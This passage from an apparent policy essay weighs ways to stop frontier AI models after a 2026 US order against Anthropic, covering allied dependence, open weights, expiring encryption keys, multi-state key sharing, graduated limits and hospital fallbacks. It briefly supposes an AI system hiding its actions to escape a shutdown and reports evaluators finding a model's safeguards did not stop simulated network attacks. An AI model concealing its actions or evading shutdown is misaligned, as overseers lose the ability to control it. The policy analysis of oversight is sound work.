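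The government declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In October it proposed its own clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the discretion this would give ministers as very broad.

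Critics fear that officials with wide discretion would use it arbitrarily. The events of 2026 support them, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without publishing a standard, and a federal court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech. Supporters of a written shutdown law can answer that both agencies acted under existing general laws, which will remain in force with fewer limits than a narrower law would set. Critics still have a point that officials may use a tested, well-equipped shutdown system more readily than one they have to improvise.

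Allied countries learned in June that a foreign government could take away a service they relied on. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in those countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. Rupak Chattopadhyay, who heads the Forum of Federations in Ottawa, said in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that "sovereignty becomes hostage to someone else's priorities". The article compares the order to an older Canadian fear that the United States could ground allied F-35 fighters by withholding software updates.

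Canada's provinces were trying to attract American data centers at the time. Graeme Harrison, who runs a Calgary fund that invests in AI infrastructure, expected the order to put "a chill" on the largest training sites outside the United States, since investors won't pay for a site if Washington can bar the use of the model it produces. Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, had described the American companies as a first step toward computers that Canadians own and run.

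Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access. The United States would reply that a model dangerous enough to stop at home is also dangerous in Canada, and that allies benefit when somebody can stop it quickly. A guarantee would therefore need an exception for emergencies, but if Washington alone decided what counted as an emergency, Canada would be little better off than before. Governments could more easily agree on notice, written reasons and time to switch suppliers, and these would have helped many customers in June.

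Some people would rather guard against a foreign shutdown than negotiate over it. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that Britain should favor domestic technology because dependence gives foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. He would profit from that policy. ITPro also cites a survey by Proton, another European company with a commercial interest in the issue, in which 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to cloud services.

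Most countries cannot afford to build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Canada's national AI strategy commits a little over C$3.5 billion, while the four largest American technology companies planned to spend US$725 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. A domestic model would also be subject to its own government's orders, so it would protect against foreign interference but not against misuse at home.

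Open-weight models are the cheaper insurance, and good ones exist. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed-weight models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable as a hedge than people assume, but also more politically exposed. China could, for example, stop its developers from publishing the next version.

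Defenders of open weights can argue that no government can take away a copy a hospital already has. The best objection to open weights is that nobody can recall the copies attackers have either, and the evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

### Keys that expire unless someone renews them

An operator could encrypt every copy of the weights and have each server fetch a new key every day. If the keyholder stopped issuing keys, the servers would shut down within a day, so officials wouldn't have to rely on six operators obeying promptly.

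Expiring credentials are common. The certificates that websites use to prove their identity typically expire within months, and many business programs check their licences regularly. Some cloud customers can revoke their own encryption keys, but chips that need a current licence to run are only a proposal.

Without such chips, the scheme depends on software that the operator could alter. A host state that wanted to keep the model online could order local staff to remove the check or to save an unencrypted copy before the key expired.

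Expiry also creates a new way for systems in different places to fail at once. In December 2018, an expired certificate in equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on the O2 network in Britain and SoftBank in Japan.

The hardest choice is how long a key should last. With a one-day key, a hospital would lose its model after a day without a connection to the keyholder, perhaps during a war. A 30-day key would get the hospital through most outages, but an isolated copy that officials wanted to stop could run for up to a month. Some customers could have longer-lasting keys than others, but a thief would then look for a copy with one of those keys.

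### Authority shared among several states

Several governments could each hold part of a key, so that none could start or stop the model alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it, while a smaller group learns nothing. ICANN, which manages the internet's naming system, uses a related method for emergencies. It has given seven people from different countries parts of what it would need to recover its most important key, and any five of them are enough.

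Suppose three states agree that a model may run only while at least two of them renew its key, and each state independently makes the right decision 95 percent of the time. The model would be shut down in 99.3 percent of cases where it should stop and in only 0.7 percent of cases where it should keep running. With a single state, those figures would be 95 and 5 percent. The model could also keep running if a war cut off one of the three governments, as long as the other two renewed the key.

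Close allies wouldn't really be independent, because they share intelligence and may all trust the same faulty report. They might also be slow to agree. The arrangement couldn't stop a host state from cutting off the electricity, and it would offer little protection from the developer's home state as long as the developer's engineers could log in and shut down the machines. The United States would therefore have to give up some of the power it used in June, and it has no obvious reason to.

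No treaty shares control of a frontier model in this way. The idea is more realistic for a model that several countries fund together, since none of them would start with sole control. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states pool their capability regionally, and members of such a project would in any case have to decide who could stop the model.

### Limits short of a full stop

Developers can already slow a model down, suspend an account or block certain requests. Anthropic's models also came back in stages after the June order. A graduated system would use steps like these before resorting to a shutdown, so that a minor problem would not cut off every customer.

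American stock exchanges, for example, have clear steps for halting and resuming trading. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. Traders know the thresholds and when trading will resume beforehand. The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020 and reopened as planned.

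The AI Kill Switch Act would make officials consider milder measures, but it sets no such thresholds, and they would be hard to write. An exchange monitors a single public number, while officials judging a model would have to weigh reports of misuse, test results and perhaps secret intelligence. The developer might dispute all of this evidence, as Anthropic did.

Limits on particular users also depend on knowing who they are, and Anthropic didn't know this in June. Checking every customer's identity beforehand would solve this but reduce privacy somewhat. Gradual steps are a poor response to a system that is already hiding its actions, because they give it more time.

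### Fallbacks for hospitals and utilities

Officials will hesitate to stop a model if patients might die as a result. Hospitals already keep generators for power cuts and paper forms for computer outages, and American health-data rules require a plan for operating in an emergency. In the EU, banks must plan how to leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function and must test their continuity plans.

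These rules weren't written for AI models, and plans can work less well than expected. In May 2021, ransomware forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service took months to recover fully. Staff who have relied on an AI model for years may find it even harder to work without one.

A fallback also fails if the event that stops the main system stops the fallback too. In June, customers could switch from Fable 5 to one of Anthropic's older models because the order covered only two models. An order against the whole company would have removed the older models as well. Likewise, a second copy in the same Gulf region would have been little use after the drone strikes. A safer backup would come from a different developer, run in a different place and, for the most urgent work, need no outside connection.

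The backup can be less capable than the main model. A hospital that uses a frontier model to summarize patient records could keep a small open-weight model on its own server for the same job. An electricity company could return to the forecasting software it used before. Either could keep working without another copy of the frontier model, so the backup wouldn't make that model harder to stop.

The British proposals would require shutdown drills at data centers, but these wouldn't show whether a hospital could cope without the model. To find out, the hospital would have to switch to its backup during a normal working day, with the main model disconnected and staff ready to reconnect it if patients were at risk.
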